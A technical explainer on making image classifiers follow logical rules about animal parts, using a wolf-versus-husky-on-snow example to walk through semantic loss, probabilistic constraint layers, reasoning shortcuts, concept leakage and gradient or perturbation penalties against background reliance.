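The usual solution is to compile the formula once, before training, into a circuit that replaces "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition. This gives the right probability only if the parts of each "and" share no predicates and the parts of each "or" exclude each other. The rule "not wolf, or wolf_part" fails the second condition, so adding its parts gives $0.1+0.2=0.30$, which is too high. Rewriting it as "not wolf, or (wolf and wolf_part)" gives the correct value, $0.1+0.9\times0.2=0.28$. Evaluating a circuit and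 computing its slopes takes time proportional to its size. For "exactly one of $n$ classes", compilation reduces the work from about $n^2$ steps to about $n$.

Some formulas have no small circuit. Li et al. found semantic loss intractable on three of their four tasks and could run it only on the digit task. He et al. compiled each rule separately and combined the results, which still took about three times as much computation as their own loss. The extra computation hardly matters for a handful of rules with two or three predicates each, as in the wolf case, but it becomes a concern when hundreds of rules share predicates.

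Stopping the compilation early gives a circuit that covers only some of the satisfying combinations. AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) explains that this is risky because the probability may be nearly right while some slopes have the wrong sign. In the husky example, if the partial circuit covered only the combination "wolf with wolf_part", its value would be $ab=0.18$, and the network could increase that value by raising the probability of wolf as well as that of wolf_part.

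LUBAC, the article's remedy, keeps a second circuit for the violating combinations found so far. Subtracting their probability from 1 gives an upper bound, which together with the lower bound limits the error in the slopes. Building both circuits takes almost no extra time. In tests, using both bounds gave steadier results than using either alone, although a single bound sometimes generalised better. The tests involved estimating the parameters of Bayesian networks, which are probability models drawn as graphs, so the method's value for image classifiers is still unknown.

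### Layers that guarantee the rule

A penalty discourages violations during training but doesn't guarantee that the trained network will follow the rule. With semantic loss, for example, 30% of the predicted grid paths were still invalid. Other methods build the rule into the network's last layer, so every output satisfies it.

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, do this by multiplying two functions and rescaling the result:

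$$p(\mathbf{y}\mid x)=\frac{q(\mathbf{y}\mid x)\,c(x,\mathbf{y})}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ assigns true or false to every predicate, $q$ is the network's probability for that assignment, and $c$ is 1 if the assignment satisfies the rules and 0 otherwise. $Z$ makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. Both $q$ and $c$ are circuits, so the calculation takes time proportional to their size. Earlier layers that guaranteed the rules would be satisfied accepted only certain kinds of rule or became too slow for moderately complicated ones.

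Applied to the husky's four combinations, the layer removes "wolf without wolf_part" and divides the other three by 0.28:

| wolf | wolf_part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| true | false | 0.72 | 0 |
| false | true | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| false | false | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The most likely answer is now a wolf with a wolf part. The layer has enforced the rule perfectly, but both predictions are now wrong, where before only one was. The probability of wolf has fallen from 0.9 to 0.64, and that of the part has risen from 0.2 to 0.71. These changes, 0.26 and 0.51, are exactly the amounts by which the penalty pushes the two logits, so the layer immediately makes the same uneven correction that the penalty encourages gradually.

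The layer also removes the rule's training signal from unlabelled pictures. Its outputs always satisfy the rule, so an unlabelled picture of a husky on snow produces no violation to penalize. If the picture were labelled, it would still contribute to training through the label loss.

Ahmed and colleagues' layer has one clear advantage over the usual semantic loss. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) proved that a network with independent predicates can bring the semantic loss to zero only by giving some of them a probability of exactly 0 or 1. For the wolf rule, that means 0 for wolf or 1 for the part. Suppose a blurred picture is equally likely to show a wolf with a hanging tail or a husky with a curled one. Both possibilities satisfy the rule, but an independent network can represent the doubt only by giving each predicate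 a probability of 0.5. "Wolf without the part" then has a probability of 0.25, which incurs a penalty of 0.29. The penalty therefore favours overconfidence even when doubt is justified. The layer's function $q$ can represent links between predicates, so it can divide its probability between the two real possibilities.

Ahmed and colleagues report higher accuracy than competing methods on path-finding, preference ranking and hierarchical labels, where the rules hold without exception. Rules about visible parts have exceptions. If someone correctly labels a wolf walking away from the camera as "wolf, no muzzle visible", the layer gives that label a probability of zero, and the label loss becomes infinite. A rule about muzzles or tails is therefore better left as a penalty, while a taxonomy rule such as "wolf → canine" can safely go into the layer.

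## Making the part predicates mean parts

A rule constrains only the numbers the network produces, whether it works through a penalty or a final layer. The rule wolf(x) → hanging_tail(x) can correct the snow shortcut only if the number called hanging_tail(x) depends on the animal's tail. The link between a predicate's name and what the network detects is the predicate's grounding. Training never uses the name, although people who read it assume the link exists.

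### When "hanging tail" means snow

Suppose hanging_tail is one more output of the network, and nobody has marked the tails in the pictures. Every training wolf stands on snow and every training husky on grass. Training uses the class labels and two rules, wolf(x) → hanging_tail(x) and husky(x) → not hanging_tail(x). Together they require "yes" for wolves on snow and "no" for huskies on grass. They leave the other two kinds of picture open, so four meanings of hanging_tail fit the training data perfectly:

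| What hanging_tail detects | Wolf on snow | Husky on grass | Husky on snow | Wolf on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hanging tail | yes | no | no | yes |
| Snow | yes | no | yes | no |
| A hanging tail and snow together | yes | no | no | no |
| A hanging tail or snow | yes | no | yes | yes |

The label loss and the penalty are zero for all four meanings. Snow is the easiest to detect, so training is likely to settle on it. Dropping the husky rule doubles the number of meanings to eight, one of which is "yes" for every picture.

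This also undermines the use of unlabelled counterexamples. If the hanging_tail detector responds to snow instead of tails, then for a husky on snow the classifier predicts "wolf" and the detector outputs "yes". The rule is satisfied, so the extra picture has no effect.

Labelled pictures of huskies on snow and wolves on grass rule out the last three rows of the table, but they don't ensure that hanging_tail responds to the tail. It could respond to the animal's eyes, or repeat the class output, since hanging_tail(x) = wolf(x) satisfies both rules on every possible picture of the two animals. The rules would then have added nothing, because the labels alone would have corrected the shortcut.

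### Reasoning shortcuts

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, say that a model takes a reasoning shortcut if it fits the training labels as well as any model could, but its concepts differ from the true ones. In simplified form, let $f(x)$ be the concept values that the network gives picture $x$, $f^*(x)$ the true values, and $\beta$ the rules that turn concept values into a label. A reasoning shortcut is a network with

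$$\beta(f(x))=\beta(f^*(x))\ \text{ for every training picture, but }\ f(x)\neq f^*(x)\ \text{ for some picture.}$$

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate this with a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. It should therefore stop for a pedestrian alone, a red light alone, or both. A network that mistakes any of these combinations for another still stops correctly. If it can label each combination independently, there are $3^3=27$ ways to label the three, and only one is right. The mistake matters when the rules change. If the network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency would drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

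More data does not solve the car's problem. Marconato and colleagues show that if the rules give the same label to different combinations of concepts, even unlimited labelled data may not single out the correct concepts. *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (Bembenek and Murray, 2024) gives an extreme case. A network reads two handwritten bits, and a program computes their exclusive or. If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, the program's answer is always right, although the network always misreads both bits.

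The snow case differs from these examples because checking the training pictures doesn't reveal the error. The car's network gives wrong concept values on its training pictures, so someone who checked a few of them for pedestrians would notice. But in the fully biased wolf collection, a hanging_tail predicate that means snow gives the correct value on every training picture, so only a husky on snow or a wolf on grass exposes the error.

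### Counting the unintended meanings

Takemura and colleagues treat the question of whether rules fix the meanings of predicates as a search problem. Their smallest example has four network outputs, $n_0$ to $n_3$, which should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each digit belongs to exactly one output, and there are two rules:

$$n_0+n_3=3,\qquad n_1+n_2=3.$$

The output $n_0$ can stand for any of the four digits, and the first rule then determines $n_3$. Two digits remain for $n_1$, and the last one goes to $n_2$. This gives $4\times2=8$ assignments:

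| $n_0$ | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | intended |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | unintended |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | unintended |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | unintended |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | unintended |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | unintended |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | unintended |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | unintended |

If two outputs could share a digit, there would be 16 assignments.

A few labels can be enough to identify the intended assignment. Stating that $n_0$ stands for 0 leaves only the first two rows, and adding that $n_1$ stands for 1 leaves only the intended one. A label with $r$ possible answers can divide the candidates into at most $r$ groups, so distinguishing $M$ assignments takes at least $\log_r M$ labels. Here $\log_4 8=1.5$, so at least two labels are needed. In the worst case, one has to label every output on which the candidates disagree.

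Takemura and colleagues ran the search on eight benchmarks, stopping at 10,000 solutions. Four of them show the range:

| Benchmark | Outputs | Unintended assignments | If no two outputs share a meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half (sums of the digits 0–4) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (sums of selected pairs of digits) | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of coloured shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
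| BDD-OIA (driving scenes) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

For Kandinsky and BDD-OIA they used only a handful of synthetic examples, so a full training set might exclude many of these assignments. Even so, arithmetic restricts what the outputs can mean much more than a rule such as "stop if any of these is present", which does little to distinguish the items it lists. To repair BDD-OIA, their procedure had to fix the meanings of all 21 outputs one at a time, although it does not look for the smallest number that would be enough.

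Rules about animal parts resemble the driving rules more than arithmetic. If the only rule is "wolf → hanging_tail and long_legs", swapping the two part predicates leaves it unchanged, so the network may use hanging_tail to mean legs. The class prediction would not suffer, since both features belong to the wolf. The search also considers only the meanings on its list. If the list contains tails, legs and muzzles, a successful check shows that no rearrangement of these satisfies the rules, but a predicate could still mean snow.

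### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

In a concept bottleneck model, the class depends only on the $k$ concept scores:

$$c_i=g_i(x),\qquad \hat y=h(c_1,\dots,c_k)$$

The function $h$ is usually simple, such as a weighted sum, so that people can see which concepts led to an answer. If concept labels exist, training adds a loss for each score that differs from its label. Without concept labels, the model learns whatever scores help to predict the class.

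Even with concept labels, the scores can reveal the background, as with the muzzle detector that gives 0.99 on snow and 0.90 on grass. If every animal in the collection has a visible muzzle, that detector is 100% accurate by the usual threshold of 0.5. The final layer can nevertheless compute the probability of "wolf" as

$$\sigma\big(100\,(c_{\text{muzzle}}-0.945)\big),$$

which is 0.99 on snow and 0.01 on grass. In the fully biased collection, this lowers the average label loss from 0.69 to 0.01 and costs only about 0.06 in concept loss. Researchers call this leakage. The effect is the same as if the final layer had received the background directly.

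Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the final layer removes this leak, because both values become 1. It also removes the gradient used for training, so training requires a workaround. Rounding cannot help if the detector's errors depend on the background, for example if it misses pale muzzles against snow.

A bottleneck can also use the shortcut without leakage. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, point out that if two concepts are strongly correlated, the final layer can use either one. If snow is on the concept list, even a bottleneck with perfect detectors can classify by snow. To prevent this, the designer has to leave snow off the list or block its connection to the class, as in the models of Kalampalikis and colleagues.

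### Models that learn concepts and rules together

Bortolotti and colleagues tested models that had to learn their concepts from class labels. Given pairs of handwritten digits, the models predicted either the sum or only whether it was odd or even. The sum task has no reasoning shortcuts if the network processes each digit separately, but the parity task has many, because a network can solve it by distinguishing only odd from even digits.

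One of the models, DeepProbLog, receives the correct rule in advance and learns only the concepts. The others learn a rule as well. Because nobody tells the models which output stands for which digit, Bortolotti and colleagues first matched the outputs to the digits as well as possible. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs:

| Model | Rule | Sum: labels | Sum: concepts | Parity: labels | Parity: concepts |
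|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | given | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Concept bottleneck | learned | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | learned | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 |

The models learned the digits from labels alone when the task required all ten. When it required fewer, they still predicted the labels well, but their concepts were mostly wrong. Giving DeepProbLog the correct rule helped only partly. On computer-generated scenes of simple objects, three models also predicted labels well but concepts poorly, scoring 0.99 on labels and 0.19–0.25 on concepts.

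Another experiment comes closer to the snow problem because one combination was missing from training. The training pairs were even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, and the test pairs were even-odd. A bottleneck model can fit the training pairs by coding odd as 1 and even as 0 and subtracting the second digit from the first. That gives 1 for odd-even pairs and 0 for the others, as it should. For even-odd pairs it gives −1, which is wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues then added labels for the digits, or trained the final layer directly on the correct answers for known digits, or did both:

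| Digit labels | Training on the rule | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, even-odd pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| no | yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| yes | no | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| yes | yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The rule had no effect on the new pairs when the concepts were wrong, and correct concepts had a limited effect without the rule. For wolves, this suggests both labelling the parts and specifying how they determine the class, although a pair of digits is much simpler than an animal in a landscape.

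On the parity task, Bortolotti and colleagues tried three training methods that need no concept labels, and none improved the concept scores. The first trained the model to reconstruct the picture from its concepts, and the second trained it to spread its answers evenly over the available concepts. The third trained it to give similar concepts to altered copies of the same picture, which did keep it from merging different digits.

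### Right answers from wrong symbols

Incorrect concepts can also result from rules that are themselves imperfect. The researchers behind *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* compared two ways of supplying a program with symbols. In one, a network learned to produce symbols through the program, with labels only for the final answer. In the other, a large pretrained model, Gemini, read the symbols from the input without further training. They then selected the problems that only the trained network had answered correctly and checked its symbols:

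| Benchmark | Share of these answers with correct symbols |
|---|---|
| Family relationships described in text (CLUTRR) | 0% |
| Leaf species | 16% |
| Questions about scenes of simple objects (CLEVR) | 14% |

They call this symbol hallucination. In one CLEVR scene, the network labeled a large blue sphere as small, but the answer was still right because the program did not use that sphere. The percentages apply only to problems that Gemini got wrong, which probably include many ambiguous ones, so they don't show how often the trained network's symbols were wrong overall.

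The term also covers cases where the program cannot reach the right answer from the right symbols. The muzzle rule creates such a case whenever a wolf faces away from the camera. If the network learns to predict the hidden muzzle from the surrounding snow, a rule meant to correct the shortcut also rewards the network for detecting snow. Softening the rule reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it.

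### Part labels

The obvious remedy is to tell the network where the parts are, but the form of the labels matters. Suppose someone marks each training picture with "hanging tail: yes" or "hanging tail: no". In the fully biased collection, every picture with a hanging tail also has snow, so a snow detector would match every label. Yes-or-no labels help only if the labelled pictures include wolves on grass and huskies on snow.

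A part mask, which outlines the part in the picture, contains more information. A network that must reproduce the outline of a tail cannot succeed by marking the snow. It may still use the surroundings to judge what kind of tail it has found, so masks reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

Drawing part masks takes a lot of time. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset with 100 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and more than 400,000 part masks. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining parts in about 91,000 newly annotated pictures, or roughly five minutes per picture. At that rate, outlining the parts in 2,000 pictures of wolves and huskies would take about 175 hours.

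The ready-made labels are also too coarse for the tail rules. For most four-legged animals, the annotators outlined only the head, body, feet and tail. Wolves and huskies have all four, so someone would still have to record whether each tail hangs or curls. Adding that label takes seconds once the tail has an outline, and giving the detector only the cropped tail removes much of the background from its input.

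To extend the labels to the rest of ImageNet, the team trained a network to outline parts. Its average precision, a standard score for outlines, was 37.2 out of 100. This rose to 40.7 when the team used each picture's known class to discard impossible parts, such as a bird's head on a cat. The filter can't be used on an unlabelled picture of a husky on snow, where the wolf rules need a reliable detector.

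The team also trained a classifier to predict part labels as an additional task. Under adversarial training, which prepares a network for pictures subtly altered to fool it, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 67.8% on ordinary pictures and from 38.1% to 39.1% on altered ones. These figures don't measure whether the classifier relies less on backgrounds. The team removed the part-predicting layers after training, so the final classifier doesn't have to use the parts.

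### A few labelled prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia reduce the labelling to a few pictures per concept. Their network turns each picture into an embedding $z$. For each concept $c$, it averages the embeddings of the labelled examples to obtain a prototype $\mu_c$. The closer a new picture lies to a prototype, the more probable the concept:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'}e^{-\lVert z-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2}}$$

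Training applies the rules to all the unlabelled pictures. Each correction depends on both how badly the picture violates the rules and the distances to the prototypes, which makes it harder for a concept to drift towards an unintended meaning.

They compared DeepProbLog trained with the rules alone, the same system after pretraining on the labelled pictures, and the version with prototypes. In the first two tasks below, they labelled a single picture per concept, and the pretraining also used more than 150 altered copies. For the driving scenes, they labelled 126 pictures with 21 yes-or-no values each. The table gives the F1 scores of the concepts:

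| Task | Rules only | With pretraining | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of digits (MNIST-EvenOdd) | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Coloured shapes (Kand-Logic) | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Driving scenes (BDD-OIA) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The result for digits is impressive, but for coloured shapes the labelled pictures account for nearly all of the gain. On real driving scenes, the score doubled but remained very low, and the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs (0.13–0.15), although the network merged fewer different concepts. On the coloured shapes, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

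Photographs of wolves are more like the driving scenes than like digits, and the choice of examples can bring the background shortcut back. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first 1 for a hanging tail and −1 for a curled one, and the second 3 for snow and −3 for grass. If the hanging-tail example stands on snow and the curled-tail example on grass, the prototypes are (1, 3) and (−1, −3). A curled-tailed husky on snow has the embedding (−1, 3). Its squared distance is 4 from the hanging-tail prototype and 36 from the curled-tail one, so the network wrongly classifies its tail as hanging.

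With one example of each tail on each background, the snow and grass values cancel, and the prototypes become (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The husky's squared distances are then 13 and 9, and the network assigns a probability of 0.98 to a curled tail. These four pictures correct an error that would remain with any number of examples from the biased collection. Choosing them requires knowing that snow is the problem, which a background swap will already have revealed.

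### Scores from pretrained image-text models

Image-text models such as CLIP can score parts without part labels by comparing the picture with two captions, for example "an animal with a hanging tail" and "an animal with a curled tail", and converting the two similarities into a probability. The captions should not name the species, because "a wolf with a hanging tail" would also match a picture that merely looks like a typical wolf scene. If training leaves the image-text model unchanged, the rules cannot push its scores towards snow.

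However, the scores may depend on snow from the start. CLIP computes one embedding for the whole picture, and its accuracy falls substantially when objects appear in unusual scenes. Bortolotti and colleagues say that concept labels from large pretrained models may be unreliable. Cutting the animal out of the picture before scoring removes most of the background.

Models that find parts have had trouble with unfamiliar objects. In their work on PartImageNet++, Li and colleagues tried VLPart, which finds parts by name, and SAM, which outlines regions without naming them. VLPart gave roughly sensible names only for the kinds of parts in its training data. SAM did well where a part had a clear edge but did poorly on a camel, whose parts run into one another. A wolf's muzzle has no sharp edge either. The comparison consists of example pictures, so it gives no error rate.

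Larger general-purpose models may do better. In the early 2025 comparison of symbols, a prompted pretrained model's final answers were 15 percentage points more accurate than the trained network's on CLEVR but 31 points less accurate on leaves. Part of the leaf gap came from features that people could not see in the pictures either. Adding slight noise to the leaf pictures lowered the trained network's accuracy by 11 points and the prompted model's by 6. Newer models have probably improved on these results, but it is easy enough to test directly whether a model can judge the tail of a husky in deep snow.

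### Testing a part detector on counterexample images

The test needs pictures in which the part and the background disagree. For the tail detector, one collects wolves and huskies on snow and on grass, keeps them out of training, and has people record whether each tail hangs or curls. They should judge the tail itself, not the species. The detector's answers then go into a table of four groups. The percentages below are made up and give the share of pictures for which three different detectors report a hanging tail:

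| Tail | Background | Good tail detector | Snow detector | Mixed detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging | snow | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Hanging | grass | 90% | 0% | 71% |
| Curled | snow | 8% | 100% | 38% |
| Curled | grass | 7% | 0% | 4% |

Suppose 95% of hanging tails in the original collection appear on snow and 95% of curled tails on grass, with equal numbers of both kinds of tail. On pictures in those proportions, the good detector is 92% accurate, while the other two reach 95%. Choosing a detector by its ordinary accuracy would therefore mean rejecting the only one that detects tails. The good detector has the highest accuracy on its worst group, at 90%, compared with 62% for the mixed detector and 0% for the snow detector.

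About 100 pictures per group are enough to find a large fault. If true accuracy is 90%, the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 17 for groups of 25. If there are too few pictures of wolves on grass, pictures with pasted backgrounds can supply the rest, provided that the pictures with matching backgrounds are also composites.

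Two quick checks show whether the detector responds to tails or to snow. It should never detect a hanging tail in a snowy landscape without animals, and covering a wolf's tail should lower the score much more than covering a similar area of snow.

If the class depends on the raw part scores, one should also check whether they leak information about the background. This can be done by training a small classifier to guess the background from the part scores alone, using pictures of the same species with the same tail position. With equal numbers of snow and grass pictures, accuracy clearly above 50% on new pictures means that the scores contain information about the background. The final layer may not use that information, which can be tested by replacing the background and checking whether the class output changes.

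A detector that passes a test before rule training may fail it afterwards, because the penalty can raise the score of an absent part. Unless the detector is frozen, it should be retested on the same pictures after training.

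## Penalising reliance on the background directly

Rules about parts correct the snow shortcut indirectly, and only if the part detectors respond to parts. An irrelevance rule, such as "snow must not affect the decision", targets the shortcut itself, but testing it directly requires pairs of pictures that differ only in the background. Several methods need only one picture at a time. Someone marks the background or names the feature to ignore, and training penalises the network if changing that background or feature would change its answer.

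Penalising reliance on the background can work even when every training wolf stands on snow and every training husky on grass, a case in which true rules about parts have no effect. If a classifier detects snow, its predictions depend on the snow pixels, and a penalty on that dependence can correct the classifier without counterexample images.

### The gradient penalty

Most later work builds on a method from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, a title that Andolfi and Giunchiglia's paper on reasoning shortcuts shares. A person supplies a mask for each training picture, in which $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ of picture $n$ should not matter and 0 otherwise. The loss is

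$$L=\underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{label loss}}+\underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{gradient penalty}}+\underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{weight decay}}$$

Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the network's probability for class $k$. The derivative measures how fast the output would change if pixel $d$ became slightly brighter. Multiplying by $A_{nd}$ removes the pixels that may matter from the penalty, so it grows only with the network's sensitivity to the marked pixels. The standard weight decay term keeps the network's weights small.

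One could instead require large gradients on the animal. Ross and colleagues decided against this because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and because a network that assigns high probability to its answer should have small gradients even on relevant pixels.

The logarithm in the penalty matters for shortcuts. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of "wolf" and suppose that brightening a snow pixel raises the wolf logit at a rate of 1. The probability then changes at the rate $p(1-p)$, while the sum of the two log probabilities changes at the rate $1-2p$:

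| Probability of "wolf" | Slope of the probability | Slope of the summed logarithms (size) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

A penalty on the slope of the probability would nearly vanish on the pictures that a snow detector classifies most confidently. Penalising the slope of the summed log probabilities instead keeps the penalty large on those pictures, and it disappears only when the network gives every class equal probability. Ross and colleagues found that penalising log probabilities worked best.

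Gradients are also fast to compute, which is important because training must recompute them at every step. For a small picture of a digit, the gradients took 0.000045 seconds on a laptop, while a LIME explanation took 1.54 seconds.

In one test, Ross and colleagues made pictures of 5 × 5 pixels that a network could classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. When it was penalised for relying on the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead. This needed masks marking the corners in about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the dataset. Fifty masks were enough if every training batch included some pictures with masks.

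Their Decoy MNIST dataset is closer to the snow problem. It adds a small grey square to a random corner of each handwritten digit. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training pictures but is random in the test pictures. Ordinary training reached 99.6% accuracy on the training pictures and 55% on the test pictures. With masks over the squares, test accuracy rose to about the 96% that the same network reaches on digits without squares.

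Ross and colleagues also tried to do without hand-made masks. They trained a network, marked the pixels with the steepest gradients as irrelevant, and trained another network with that mask. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy, although after several repetitions some networks began to use the squares again. The procedure yields several accurate networks that use different features. The next network might well use snow if the first used the wolf's anatomy, so a person has to choose between them.

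### When a small gradient hides a large effect

A gradient describes only very small changes, while replacing snow with grass is a large one. Let $z$ describe the background, from 0 for grass to 1 for snow, and consider two made-up classifiers that use nothing else:

$$u_1=8\,(z-0.5),\qquad u_2=4\tanh\big(10\,(z-0.5)\big)$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the wolf logits. Both classifiers give "wolf" a probability of 1.8% on grass and 98.2% on snow, so they depend equally on the background. $u_1$ rises steadily with a slope of 8, while $u_2$ is almost flat near grass and snow and jumps in between, so its slope on the training pictures is only 0.007. The penalty squares the slope, so it is more than a million times smaller for $u_2$ than for $u_1$. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the jump more abrupt, while the classifier still relies on snow.

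Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) analysed this weakness in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. For a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions, they proved that even with zero gradients at every training point, the output can still change when the irrelevant feature changes by more than a little. Only strong smoothing keeps the change small. They saw the same thing in a small network with one relevant and one irrelevant input. The boundary between the classes did not depend on the irrelevant input near each training point, but it bent between those points, and straightening it required strong weight decay. Weight decay discourages abrupt jumps because they require large weights, but smaller weights can also weaken the response to useful features.

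Their alternative is to change the marked pixels and require the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta\sum_n\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),y_n\big)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\big)\Big]$$

The mask $m_n$ is 1 on irrelevant pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the change $\epsilon$ affects only the background. No pixel may change by more than $\kappa$. The maximum selects the change that worsens the answer most. This method adapts training against adversarial attacks, which may alter any pixel, by leaving the animal unchanged.

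Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Heo and colleagues tried several approximations. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the background step by step in the direction that raises the loss, but it may miss the worst case. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain the network's output for every permitted change. This covers the worst case but becomes impractical for networks of more than a few layers. A simpler approximation averages the loss over random noise.

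Perturbations work less well when the background contains many pixels. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that has $D$ irrelevant inputs, each equal to the label, and one relevant input that equals the label plus noise with variance $1/K$. Training with random perturbations gives the relevant input the weight $K/(D+K)$. If $K=10$, the relevant input gets 50% of the total weight when there are 10 irrelevant inputs, but only 1% when there are 1,000. Each background pixel then has so little weight that perturbing it hardly changes the output, even though the background pixels together determine the answer.

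The gradient penalty doesn't have this problem to the same extent, so Heo and colleagues combined the two. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Training | Digits with decoys | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label loss only | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Group DRO | 28.1% | 58.0% | 58.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Perturbations (PGD) | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
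| Perturbations and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The combination helps so much in this experiment because the decoys fill half of each picture. The comparison is unfair to group DRO, which had no masks. For the digits and leaves, its groups were the classes, so it could not give more weight to pictures with unusual backgrounds.

The leaf task was to tell healthy leaves from diseased ones, and ordinary networks had learned to use the nutrient solution behind the leaves. Heo and colleagues had no pictures from outside the laboratory, so they replaced the background of the test pictures with a uniform average colour. A network trained to ignore disturbances in the background is well prepared for that change, so its performance on leaves in a field could be different.

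A single worst-group figure can hide a drop in accuracy on another group, as the skin lesion results show. About half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch next to them, and a network can learn that a patch means "benign". The gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. The combined method reached 69.6% on benign lesions without a patch and 70.4% on cancers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from classifying more lesions as benign, which in a clinic would mean missing more cancers.

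### Searching for the steepest gradient nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, merge the two ideas into one penalty. Instead of measuring the gradient only at the training picture, they look for the largest gradient that occurs when the background changes by up to $\epsilon$:

$$\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\epsilon}\big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f_\theta(x+m\odot\xi)\big\rVert$$

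The method's name is R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". Applied to the classifier $u_2$ on a picture with snow, a wider search finds a steeper slope:

| Search distance from snow | Steepest slope of $u_2$ |
|---|---|
| 0 (the ordinary gradient penalty) | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 40 |

If the slope is at most $\delta$ everywhere within the search distance, no background change within that distance can alter the output by more than $\delta\epsilon$. Ghitu and colleagues derive a slightly looser bound, $\delta\epsilon(1+\epsilon/2)$. But the guarantee does not cover larger changes, and replacing snow with grass changes many pixels by a large amount. A search that extends only 0.1 from snow would miss nearly all of the jump.

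This maximum is also too hard to compute, so R4 has three versions. Rand-R4 tries random backgrounds and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 follows the gradient towards worse backgrounds, as PGD does. Cert-R4 uses interval bounds to calculate a value that the maximum cannot exceed.

Unlike the penalty above, the formulas that Ghitu and colleagues print for these versions measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the original picture, rather than how large it is. The classifier $u_1$ uses only snow, but its slope is 8 everywhere, so the gradient doesn't move and the measure is zero. An implementation should therefore penalise the gradient's size as well.

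Worst-group accuracy on three of their datasets was as follows:

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label loss only | 22.4% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 64.8% | 63.0% |
| Perturbations (IBP) and gradient penalty | 88.1% | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9% | 66.5% | 78.2% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5% | 79.2% | 66.7% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 82.3% | 71.5% |

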